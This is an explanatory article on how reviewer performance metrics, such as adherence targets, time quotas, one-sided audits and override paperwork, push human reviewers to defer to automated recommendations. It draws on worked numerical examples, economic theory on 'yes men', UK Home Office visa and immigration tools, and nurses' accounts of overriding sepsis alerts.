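# Reviewer performance metrics that penalize disagreement with automated recommendations

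## What does it mean to penalize a reviewer for disagreeing with a machine?

Many organizations that use software to make decisions about people have an employee approve or change the result. For example, an insurer's software forecasts how long a patient will need nursing care, a welfare office's software determines whether an applicant qualifies for benefits, and a social media company's software flags a post for removal. The employee is the *reviewer*, and the software's decision, score or forecast is the *recommendation*. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the recommendation.

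Reviewers are there to catch mistakes, but they are also employees, and an employer can score their work in ways that leave them worse off for overriding a recommendation than for approving it. A lower score, a longer working day or a form to fill in can be a penalty, just as a fine or a reprimand can, if it falls only on reviewers who disagree with the machine.

### One claim, from forecast to appeal

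In a hypothetical insurance claim, a 78-year-old man breaks his hip, has surgery and moves to a nursing facility to learn to walk again. His insurer's software compares him with earlier patients and forecasts a stay of 14 days. A nurse who reviews claims for the insurer receives the forecast. She reads the therapist's notes, sees that he cannot yet climb the three steps to his front door, and thinks 21 days would be right.

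If she accepts the forecast, the insurer stops paying on day 14 and she opens the next claim. If she overrides it, she has to write down a reason and get her supervisor to sign. The insurer allots a *handle time* of ten minutes to a claim like this one. Accepting takes her eight minutes and overriding takes thirty. The *override cost* is the extra 22 minutes, together with the paperwork, the signature and any risk of discipline.

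A few weeks later an auditor marks each decision in a sample of the nurse's work right or wrong. The share marked right is her *quality score*. The auditor's answer key ought to be *ground truth*, the correct decision as established independently of both the software and the nurse. Ground truth is hard to establish for the man with the broken hip, because if he goes home on day 14, nobody finds out how he would have done with another week.

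He may also appeal. If a second person reviews the file and grants the extra week, the insurer learns that the forecast was probably wrong. But this can happen only if the nurse accepted the forecast. If she had overridden it, he would have had his 21 days and no reason to complain, so no appeal would have confirmed that she was right.

Meanwhile, the insurer can easily compute the nurse's *agreement rate*, the share of her decisions that match the recommendation. Measuring this rate does her no harm by itself, but problems start when a manager wants it to be high.

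### Four ways to make disagreement costly

Suppose the nurse sees 48 claims in an eight-hour day, and the forecast is wrong on seven of them.

The nurse's employer can set an *adherence target*, a stated goal for how closely decisions must follow the recommendation, like the reported target at a UnitedHealth subsidiary of staying within 1 percent of an algorithm's forecast. If the target is 95 percent agreement, she can override the recommendation on only two claims a day. Seven need an override, so to meet the target she has to follow the recommendation on the other five, even if nobody tells her to.

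A quality score can unintentionally have the same effect. The auditor opens the file of the man with the broken hip, sees a forecast of 14 days and a decision of 21, and marks an error. Here the reviewer is being graded against the model itself. The reviewer can also be graded against a human judgment that the model has already influenced, such as an earlier reviewer's approval or the opinion of an auditor who saw the forecast before reading the notes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a study of mammogram readers in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy, and it recommends hiding the model's output from auditors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) says that people who check relevance labels produced by a language model often slip into passive agreement as they tire, so the evaluation comes to mirror the model. Neither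 paper is about scoring employees, but an audit department that works this way will reward reviewers for agreeing with the model.

The choice of files to audit also matters, because a manager who audits only overrides will find mistakes only among overrides. In a *symmetric audit*, the auditor checks agreements and overrides at known rates and by the same standard. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* similarly recommends that where disagreement triggers a second look, a random sample of agreements should get one too, because the reviewer and the machine may have made the same error.

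A time quota can also penalize disagreement. An acceptance takes the nurse eight minutes and an override takes thirty, so she can fit four overrides into her shift. Correcting all seven bad forecasts would keep her almost an hour past the end of it. The insurer may have chosen ten minutes as a fair average for a claim without considering the software, but the quota still limits how many errors she has time to correct. The productivity score that Cigna reportedly kept for its doctors raises the same issue.

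A small exercise gives some idea of what such a pace is like. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three people with relevant expertise to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which comes to less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer individually, and found this ineffective and frustrating. (The workshops were about interface design, and nobody's job depended on the result.)

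*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that when a general-purpose AI system takes over an analyst's reasoning, the reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out independently, so an agency gets the promised automation only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. The paper exempts narrow tools, where the reviewer only decides whether a score makes sense in its wider context. A length-of-stay forecast is a narrow tool, but judging it in context still requires reading the therapist's notes, and a tight enough quota leaves no time for that.

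Finally, an employer can attach conditions to the override itself: written reasons, a supervisor's signature, or discipline if the override turns out badly. Such rules often have a legitimate purpose. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that agencies, including Allegheny County's child welfare department, already use measures such as written justification and supervisor approval, and wants researchers to test whether these improve decisions. They might, because a reviewer who has to explain an override may think harder about it. But she may also accept the recommendation to avoid writing an explanation, particularly if agreeing doesn't require one. For that reason, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend requiring a documented reason for agreement as well.

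One reviewer can face several of these burdens at once. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to apply the written rules on welfare eligibility. The city stresses in its public register that the caseworker has the final say. A legal advisor from a civil society organization pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers make that decision. The advisor suggested that they might be short of time and have to write a report justifying each deviation to quality staff, who check whether it is warranted. This was an outsider's guess, and none of the study's eight participants was a caseworker. But the researchers did find in the city's own impact assessment that nobody tracked the tool's error rate. According to the assessment, errors happened but were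 too marginal to quantify. If the advisor guessed right, the city was checking caseworkers' deviations from the tool without measuring how often the tool was wrong.

Adherence targets and threats of discipline for overriding are explicit. A manager has decided that disagreement is undesirable and has told the staff. Time quotas and badly keyed quality scores are mostly by-products of ordinary management, since employers want predictable costs and consistent decisions with or without software. Requirements for written reasons or sign-off fall in between, because the rule is explicit but often isn't meant to deter. An outsider can prove that a target exists by finding a memo or a slide, but showing that a quota punishes disagreement requires knowing how long each kind of decision takes. The employer's intent makes little difference to the nurse who has seven bad forecasts and time for four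 overrides.

### Seeing the error and letting it pass

Deferring to a machine to avoid a penalty can be mistaken for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, whatever the incentives. Research on automation bias is old and fairly solid. Green distinguishes between failing to act because the system gave no alert and following its advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces the bias somewhat but does not remove it.

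Two nurses might review the same claim, which has a forecast of 14 days. The first finds the forecast plausible and approves it without opening the therapist's notes. The second reads the notes and concludes that the man needs 21 days, but looks at the clock and approves 14. The insurer's records are identical, and both nurses have shown *overreliance*, which means accepting a recommendation where one's own judgment would have been better. Only the first has automation bias, because the second knew the answer and time pressure kept her from acting on it.

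Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* that overreliance comes partly from the usual designs for AI-assisted decisions, which do not make independent thought worth the effort when the machine's advice takes none. That suggests a third nurse, who leaves the notes unopened because she has learned that finding a problem only makes her day longer. She is probably both biased and penalized to some degree, and a real office may have many people like her. The distinction between bias and penalty is sound, but a researcher who has only approval logs will struggle to apply it.

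According to Faas and colleagues' summary of work by the philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. Automation bias mainly affects her knowledge, because she never gathers the information she needs. A penalty for disagreement instead weakens her motivation, and where a supervisor can refuse to sign, it also limits her power to intervene.

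The right remedy depends on why the reviewer let an error through. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known mistakes, or *seeded errors*, in a system's output to see whether the person in charge catches them. They treat a miss as direct evidence of degraded judgment and a reason to send the reviewer on a break, to other work or to retraining. But a miss shows only that the error got through, and a break will not help a reviewer who saw the error but had no time left to override it. Their other proposal suits that case better. They recommend rewarding good oversight and removing productivity targets and performance metrics that discourage scrutiny. An *override-neutral incentive* rewards reviewers for correct decisions, whether or not those decisions match the recommendation.

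### Where the concern came from

The worry about reviewers who carry responsibility without much control owes a good deal to the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its image from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the system.

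One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters, yet newspapers reported the accident as human error.

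Ben Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made by "solely" automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green found that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of a human check makes poor algorithms look acceptable while shifting responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff. In his example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, even though the chief himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

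Neither argument depends on how an employer scores its reviewers. Elish wrote about accidents, and Green's case rests on human ability and political accountability. More recent work considers the employer's role. Darapaneni and colleagues apply Elish's term to an imagined reviewer at a lender who handles about three hundred AI proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds over eight hours. They argue that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career under a throughput metric. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, wants operators to be able to act "without fear of repercussions," according to a law firm's summary of its guidance, Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025). Neither text measures what happens when an employer ignores these principles.

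Green's evidence also counts against simply having reviewers override more. Judges in several US jurisdictions have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and in experiments people's decisions about when to depart from an algorithm are typically wrong. But he also cites an evaluation of Allegheny County's child welfare tool, where staff overrode many of its errors. An employer who discourages overrides may therefore be preventing good ones or bad ones, and can't tell which from the agreement rate.

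## Why can agreement with a model not measure how good a reviewer is?

A manager who grades reviewers by how often they agree with a model assumes that the model's recommendations are right. If they always were, nobody would need a reviewer. When a recommendation is wrong, a reviewer who corrects it gets a lower grade.

### A thousand cases

Suppose reviewers decide 1,000 claims, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the model is right about 900 of them. Suppose we also know the correct answer to every claim, which real employers rarely do.

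Suppose a model makes recommendations on 1,000 claims, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who approves every recommendation agrees with the model 100 percent of the time and gets 900 claims right. A perfect reviewer overrides the 100 wrong recommendations and gets all 1,000 claims right, but agrees with the model only 90 percent of the time. Ranking the two by agreement would therefore put the worse reviewer first.

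Now the employer sets an adherence target of 97 percent, which allows 30 overrides. The perfect reviewer spots 100 errors but has to let 70 pass, so her accuracy falls to 93 percent. Training cannot raise any reviewer's accuracy above 93 percent while the target holds, because 30 overrides can fix at most 30 errors.

Two reviewers with identical agreement rates can differ in accuracy. If each overrides 87 recommendations, a skilled reviewer might correct 60 errors and spoil 27 decisions that the model had right. A reviewer who picks her 87 cases at random would correct about 9 errors and spoil about 78 good decisions, since nine in ten recommendations are right. The skilled reviewer is about ten percentage points more accurate.

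| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Perfect, under a 97% target | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 93.0% |
| Skilled | 87 | 60 | 27 | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| Random | 87 | about 9 | about 78 | 91.3% | about 83.0% |

In a yes-or-no case, every override either corrects an error or spoils a right decision. So:

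- agreement rate = 1 − (corrections + spoiled decisions) / cases
- accuracy = model's accuracy + (corrections − spoiled decisions) / cases

Agreement depends on the sum of a reviewer's correct and mistaken overrides, and accuracy depends on the difference between them. If the software is 90 percent accurate, a reviewer with 91.3 percent agreement could be anywhere from 81.3 to 98.7 percent accurate. The range narrows as agreement rises. It is 87 to 93 percent at the 97 percent agreement target, and at full agreement the reviewer's accuracy is exactly 90 percent. A manager can therefore infer from a very high agreement rate that the reviewer is about as accurate as the software alone.

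The same target also affects the two middling reviewers in opposite ways. If the random reviewer cuts her overrides to 30, still choosing them at random, her accuracy rises to 87.6 percent. If the skilled reviewer drops 57 of her overrides without knowing which were correct, her accuracy falls to about 91.1 percent. A manager who knows only that both reviewers agree with the model 91.3 percent of the time can't tell whose accuracy the target will improve.

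A length-of-stay forecast has more than two possible answers, so a reviewer can override a wrong forecast and still be wrong. For example, a nurse might change 14 days to 16 when the patient needs 21.

### Correcting for chance

Statisticians have long known that raw agreement can mislead, and their usual fix is a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach if each gave yes and no answers at their usual rates but at random:

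kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the model recommends yes in half of the 1,000 claims, chance agreement is 50 percent, regardless of how often the reviewer says yes. The rubber-stamper's kappa is then 1.00, the skilled and random reviewers both get 0.83, and the perfect reviewer gets the lowest score, 0.80. With a different mix of yes and no recommendations, these values change, and the skilled and random reviewers, who each made 87 overrides, may get slightly different scores depending on which kind of case they overrode. But kappa only corrects for chance agreement between two raters, and its formula has no term for whether an override was right.

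*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) offers a more useful refinement from experiments on how people take advice. Participants made a prediction, saw an algorithm's, and could then revise their own. Besides an "agreement fraction," the researchers computed a "switch fraction," the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the algorithm's prediction. The perfect reviewer under the 97 percent target would have a switch fraction of 70 percent, which is a good sign that something is pressuring her to agree. However, an employer can calculate this fraction only if reviewers record an opinion before they see the recommendation, and some switches are improvements.

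### Auditors who have seen the answer

A quality score based on an auditor's judgment of who was right can have the same problem if the auditor sees the model's recommendation first. Suppose an auditor reviews each of the 1,000 files with the recommendation displayed. She recognizes every correct recommendation as correct, but she also accepts 50 of the model's 100 errors as correct.

She marks the perfect reviewer wrong on the 50 errors she missed and the rubber-stamper wrong on the 50 she noticed, so both get a quality score of 95 percent. If she notices fewer than half of the errors, the rubber-stamper scores higher. If she always sides with the model, the quality score equals the agreement rate.

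An audit like this isn't worthless. It would give the random reviewer about 87 percent, because the auditor does recognize good decisions that somebody has spoiled. What she fails to credit is the correction of errors, which is the reason for having a reviewer at all. Nor is a catch rate of one half far-fetched, given how badly wrong AI suggestions misled the radiologists in the mammogram study mentioned earlier. (Who wrote the answer key matters just as much in audits of content moderators.)

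### Training the next model on the reviewers' decisions

Reviewers' past decisions are a cheap source of training data for updating the model. Suppose the insurer treats each final decision as the correct answer and tests the current model against them. The model scores 100 percent on the rubber-stamper's files and 97 percent on those of the perfect reviewer who had to meet the 97 percent target, although its true accuracy is 90 percent. This test measures the agreement rate, so a 97 percent target makes the model appear 97 percent accurate. A manager could then sincerely cite that figure as a reason to raise the target to 98 percent.

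The next version then learns the 70 uncorrected errors as right answers. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, warn that updates can amplify a model's errors unless somebody works to prevent it. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines a simplified version of the loop, in which each new training example comes either from human annotators or from the deployed model's own predictions. An approval given without thought belongs with the predictions, even though it has an employee's name on it. Retraining made the classifiers more accurate overall but also more biased, so a company that watches only overall accuracy could miss the damage. Whether the loop stays stable depends on the model's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*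 (2024) lists studies of such amplification in fields from resource allocation to clinical trials.

The model's forecasts can still shape its training data if the insurer trains it on what happened to patients instead of on what its nurses decided. If the insurer stops paying for the man with the broken hip on day 14 and he goes home that day, his record shows a 14-day stay, as the model forecast. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) makes the more general point that clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model change the distribution of outcomes in future data.

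Acting on a bad forecast makes it look right at the insurer, but in other settings acting on a good forecast can make it look wrong. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe this problem for risk scores that already prompt interventions, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. If a hospital's score flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, the nurses may watch him closely and he may stay well, and a new model trained on his record will rate patients like him as low risk. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that leaving out outcomes the model may have affected could reduce the contamination. An insurer that routinely ends stays because of its forecasts might then have to leave out most of its data.

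### Prendergast's yes men

Economists have studied a version of this problem with a human boss in place of the model. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast showed why workers conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluation, even if nobody likes flattery.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the assumptions. A boss needs to estimate some quantity. An employee can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The boss also has her own, rougher estimate. She can't observe his effort, and nobody will ever learn the true value. She can compare his report only with her own estimate, so to make him work, she pays him more the closer the two are. This works well enough if he knows nothing about her estimate, because careful work brings him nearer to the truth, and the truth is his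 best guide to what she thinks. But once he can pick up hints of her opinion, he can also earn more by following them.

Suppose a nurse reads a file and estimates 22 days, but has heard that her supervisor privately thinks about 14. The errors are normal, with a variance of 1 for her own reading, 3 for the supervisor's estimate and 4 for the rumor about it, and she has no other information. As evidence about the patient, the rumor deserves one-eighth of the weight, because both the supervisor and the rumor may be off, so her honest answer is 21 days. But her bonus depends on how close she comes to the supervisor's number. The rumor and her own reading are equally good evidence about that number, so the answer that pays best is 18. The incentive therefore leads her to shade her answer by three days, even though she has not been lazy or careless.

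Prendergast concluded that firms may do better without incentive pay in such jobs, to keep their workers honest. The urge to conform causes waste even among workers who don't mind risk, and it tends to centralize decisions. A similar temptation exists with software, since a company whose reviewers only repeat the model's recommendations may well see little reason to pay them.

Other economists have questioned whether this is unavoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, and they attribute yes men to poorly designed contracts. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, are less optimistic because, in their model, paying an adviser to do research also gives her a reason to misstate how strong her findings are.

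Nyman and Cummins find that ranking employees against one another can turn them into yes men, and that individual contracts ease the problem, which is an argument against league tables of reviewers. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, count the creation of yes men among the problems with directly monitoring supervisors' decisions, so reviewers who are audited can end up trying to please the auditor too.

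Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, objects that private firms that encourage yes men lose money and tend to fail, and that the real problem lies in government. This argument assumes that firms bear the consequences of their own mistakes, but when an insurer ends a nursing stay a week early, the patient bears many of them.

### How far the theory carries over to a model

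The central mechanism of Prendergast's theory applies here. An employer who scores reviewers on agreement rewards them for matching another party's estimate, and in cases like the broken hip nobody finds out the truth later. The theory understates the problem in one respect, because Prendergast's worker has to guess the boss's opinion, while the reviewer can read the recommendation on her screen. If the nurse's honest estimate is 20 days but she can see that the model's figure is 14, the answer that scores best is 14. That would be true whatever she found in the file, so she has no reason to open it. Overcoming Bias likewise argues that a boss who reveals her estimate before the employee starts work can no longer encourage effort by rewarding agreement.

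Changing the reward doesn't completely remove this effect. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, study a worker who benefits when the manager's final estimate is close to the truth, so he gains nothing by flattering her. But he may still work less hard once the manager shares what she knows, because his own effort makes less difference to the result. The more precise her information, the more he relies on it in place of his own work. However, if her information makes his search much easier, he may work harder. A forecast that points a nurse to the right pages of the file might therefore help her, while one that gives only a number of days probably won't.

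Prendergast's theory applies less well where the model is more accurate than the person. In the theory, the boss's estimate is less accurate than the worker's, so conforming to it wastes information. If the forecast is better than anything the nurse could produce, conforming to it may improve her decisions.

Reviewers can also have reasons to disagree too much. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a manager who doesn't know which workers are skilled and an algorithm that is better informed than the unskilled ones. An unskilled worker who always followed the algorithm would reveal his lack of skill, so he sometimes overrides it to convince the manager that he is not dispensable. He does this more often when the algorithm is less certain.

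*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI because they expected a human resources manager to mark them down for using it. The study also paid workers to predict accurately how many answers each of 20 others would get right in a second job. They could see each person's accuracy and AI use in the first job, and they too gave heavy AI users lower ratings. Fear of being marked down pushed workers away from AI in this study, but they were not being judged against an adherence target. What workers believe the evaluator wants seems to matter more than any general tendency to defer to software or resist it.

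### When agreement is worth knowing

Agreement rates are still useful for deciding whose files to read. If a manager knows the model is right 90 percent of the time, then a reviewer who agrees with it on 97 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no cases has let at least 70 errors through. A reviewer at 75 percent agreement has overridden the model 250 times, and since there were only 100 errors to correct, at least 150 of her overrides were wrong. Neither figure identifies the bad decisions, and the second reviewer may have had an unusually hard batch, but both reviewers' files are worth reading. The files of an office where agreement jumps from 88 to 98 percent in a month are worth reading too. The company may have improved the model or changed the mix of cases, or the staff may have stopped questioning the model's recommendations.

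Agreement is a reasonable measure of a reviewer when the model's error rate is known and very low. If the model is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, a reviewer who overrides it 87 times has reversed at least 86 correct decisions, and her accuracy must be between 91.2 and 91.4 percent. But the error rate has to be measured against ground truth on the same kinds of cases and the same version of the software. It can't be estimated from approvals by reviewers who have an adherence target. The Dutch city with the welfare tool would not meet these requirements.

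## Why does disagreeing cost a reviewer more than agreeing?

Reviewers can end up approving nearly everything even if their employer never looks at agreement rates, because approving is usually less work. A reviewer first has to decide whether to examine the case. If she examines it and comes to doubt the recommendation, she then has to decide whether to act on that doubt. If either examining the case or acting on the doubt is burdensome, she may approve a recommendation she should have rejected, even if her employer rewards her only for being right.

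### Whether to open the file

Holstein and colleagues model the first of these decisions. The reviewer can accept the model's answer or work the case out herself. She gains γ for a right decision and loses β for a wrong one, and working the case out costs her λ in time or mental effort. If P_AI is the model's chance of being right and P_H is hers, then on average:

- accepting is worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β
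- working it out is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

She accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a nurse gains one point for a right decision, loses one for a wrong one, and considers the effort of working through a file equivalent to losing 0.2 points. Then λ/(γ + β) is 0.2/2, or 0.1, so a nurse who would be right 90 percent of the time defers to any model that is right at least 80 percent of the time. If the model is right 85 percent of the time, she averages 0.7 points a claim by accepting its recommendations and 0.6, after subtracting effort, by working through the files herself. Over 1,000 claims, accepting leads to about 150 mistakes, compared with about 100 if she worked through the files.

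In this model, the reviewer knows both probabilities exactly and defers because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the incentives, not to train people or improve the software's explanations. They tested a bonus for independent work on 180 participants.

Larger rewards and penalties also help. If a right decision earns five points and a wrong one loses five, the nurse defers only to models that are right at least 88 percent of the time. But this works only if the employer knows which decisions are right. If the employer treats the model's recommendations as the right answers, a larger reward gives the nurse more reason to accept them.

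The model leaves out a good deal, including that a real nurse can skim the notes instead of choosing between full work and none, and that she probably cares what happens to the patient, which has the same effect as a larger β. In the model, examining the file takes the same effort whether she then agrees or disagrees. Disagreeing adds a separate burden at the second decision.

### Whether to act on a doubt

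Suppose the nurse has read the file and now doubts the recommendation. Holstein and colleagues do not model what she does next, so the threshold below is an extension of their payoffs, not a result from their paper. Assume the case has a yes-or-no answer, she thinks the model is wrong with probability p, and overriding lowers her payoff by k more than agreeing does.

- overriding is worth p·γ − (1 − p)·β − k
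- agreeing is worth (1 − p)·γ − p·β

She overrides only if:

p > 1/2 + k/(2(γ + β))

Without a penalty for overriding, a reviewer would override the model whenever she thought it was more likely wrong than right. If she gains one point for a right decision, loses one for a wrong decision, and loses another 0.8 for each override, she has to be more than 70 percent sure the model is wrong before overriding improves her expected score. If she is only 65 percent sure, she approves, and if her confidence is well calibrated, 65 of every 100 such approvals are mistakes. Once the penalty is above 2 points, she scores better by approving even when she is certain the model is wrong, because a right decision earns only two points more than a wrong one.

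The reviewer needs even more confidence to override a length-of-stay forecast, because she also has to be right about the replacement. Say she is 80 percent sure that 14 days is wrong but only 50 percent sure that 21 is right, and the auditor gives no credit for coming close. Overriding raises her chance of being right from 20 to 50 percent, which is worth 0.6 points, but she loses 0.8 points by overriding, so she approves the 14 days. In a yes-or-no case, being 80 percent sure that the recommendation was wrong would have been enough to justify an override.

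A penalty for overriding the model can also stop a reviewer from opening the file at all. Suppose the model is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no claims, and she can find out for certain whether it is right on a given claim by reading the file, which takes effort equivalent to 0.2 points. If overriding carries no penalty, reading gains her two points on each claim the model gets wrong, or an average of 0.4 points per claim, which is twice the effort. If overriding carries a 1.2-point penalty, she gains only 0.8 points on each of those claims, or an average of 0.16 points per claim, which is less than the effort. She then stops reading files and misses errors she would still have overridden if she had found them.

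Some employers also punish a wrong override more heavily than a wrong agreement. If the extra punishment is d, the reviewer overrides only if:

p > (γ + β + d + k)/(2(γ + β) + d)

If the nurse loses three points for a wrong override and still loses one for a wrong agreement, she has to be 80 percent sure the model is wrong before overriding it, up from 70 percent. Paperwork can deter even a reviewer who is certain, but the larger penalty deters her only if she expects the auditor to side with the model.

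Uneven checking has the same effect, even without a harsher rule for overrides. Suppose the employer penalizes every mistake an auditor finds by the same amount and doesn't reward right decisions, but the auditor reads every override and only one agreement in ten. The expected penalty for a wrong agreement is then a tenth of that for a wrong override. To keep her expected penalty low, the nurse should override only when she is at least about 91 percent sure the recommendation is wrong, even if there is no form to fill in.

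### Red, Amber and Green visa applications

From 2015, the part of the UK Home Office that decides visa applications used a "streaming tool" to sort them by risk. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, by the chief inspector of borders and immigration (Bolt, 2017), described how two offices used it. The tool put each application through a series of yes-or-no questions and rated it Green, Amber or Red. Managers told the inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk and that the officer made the decision. But if an officer decided to approve a Red application or refuse a Green one, the Home Office treated this as a deviation, which a manager had to review before the applicant got an answer.

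| Rating and decision | Copies of evidence to keep | Manager's review because of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Green, approved | None | No |
| Green, refused | Relevant documents | Yes |
| Red, approved | Relevant documents | Yes |
| Red, refused | Relevant documents | No |

The officer also had to write a note for every approval and a letter for every refusal. To approve a Red application, she first needed a manager's agreement. The manager could give it orally, but the manager, not the officer, had to write the note justifying it.

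The time allowed also depended on the rating. Croydon's daily benchmark was 75 Green visit applications or 25 Red ones, which over a seven-and-a-half-hour day comes to six minutes for a Green and eighteen for a Red. An officer who wanted to refuse a Green application was allotted six minutes to spot the problem, write the letter, copy the documents and consult a manager. Croydon officers did their own photocopying, and managers there said the benchmarks made no allowance for it. Some officers seem to have coped by not making copies. The inspectors found 47 Croydon applications with no documents on file, compared with 14 in Istanbul, where local staff could help with the copying.

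The rules did not stop officers from approving Red applications. In January and February 2017, Croydon approved 48.59 percent of its 6,421 Red visit applications. Among applications to settle in the UK, it approved a larger share of the Reds (72 percent) than of the Ambers (62.5 percent). This is evidence that a sign-off rule doesn't always make officers follow the rating. The thresholds above may explain why. Overriding a Red rating took little effort, since the officer only had to have a conversation and the manager did the writing. And a Red rating meant only that refusal was more likely than usual, so decent evidence from the applicant could easily persuade an officer that refusal would be wrong.

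Refusals of Green applications were much rarer, at 3.64 percent of 13,560. The tool may have been good at picking out safe applicants, officers may not have looked hard at these applications, or refusing may have been too much trouble. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the percentages. Bolt mainly worried that confirmation bias would lead officers to overlook evidence against the rating. He also reported that managers appeared to use the rating to justify decisions that inspectors disputed.

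The reviews used up the managers' time. Croydon officers deviated from the rating more than 3,600 times in those two months, leaving each of the office's five managers roughly 700 deviations to review. The managers said they had been unable to do any random checks of other decisions. Approved Green applications, the majority of the total, therefore went largely unchecked. Another inspection recommended a review system covering all three ratings, according to the Home Office's formal response.

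### A tool for choosing immigration cases

The campaign group Privacy International says in *Automating the hostile environment* that the Home Office withdrew the streaming tool in 2020 under threat of litigation, and that the tool discriminated between nationalities. Its main subject is another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases to immigration staff for action. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation.

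Privacy International obtained some of the training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. It reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It argues that both features push officials toward accepting. Having to explain a rejection makes it more work than an acceptance. The effect of the longer period is more ambiguous, because it gives officials more time to back down but also makes a mistaken rejection easier to correct.

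The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject any that aren't appropriate (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until a member of staff enters the action in the main casework system.

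Having no target removes one kind of pressure, but caseworkers still have to explain a rejection. The point about data entry is a better reply, because it means accepting creates work too. Rejecting takes more effort overall if the explanation takes longer than the data entry. Choosing a reason from a menu would take seconds, while writing an argument for a supervisor to read could take much longer. The ICO accepted the department's account, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not on how caseworkers use the tool.

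The Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case to take up next, never whether to grant an application or bail. But Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations. If the Home Office is right, accepting a wrong recommendation may waste a caseworker's time, though it could also expose someone to enforcement action sooner.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

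Hospitals use software that alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs fast treatment. In 2023, oncology nurse Melissa Beebe told the Wall Street Journal about an alert at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. According to a summary of the story, Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukemia. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once the software flagged a patient, and that she would have needed a physician's approval to override it. Disagreeing with the alert therefore meant finding and persuading a doctor, which she did not have to do to follow it.

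Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives a second nurse's account, from Adam Hart in Henderson, Nevada. An alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. He saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital said that it could not comment on a specific case, and that it regards AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it.

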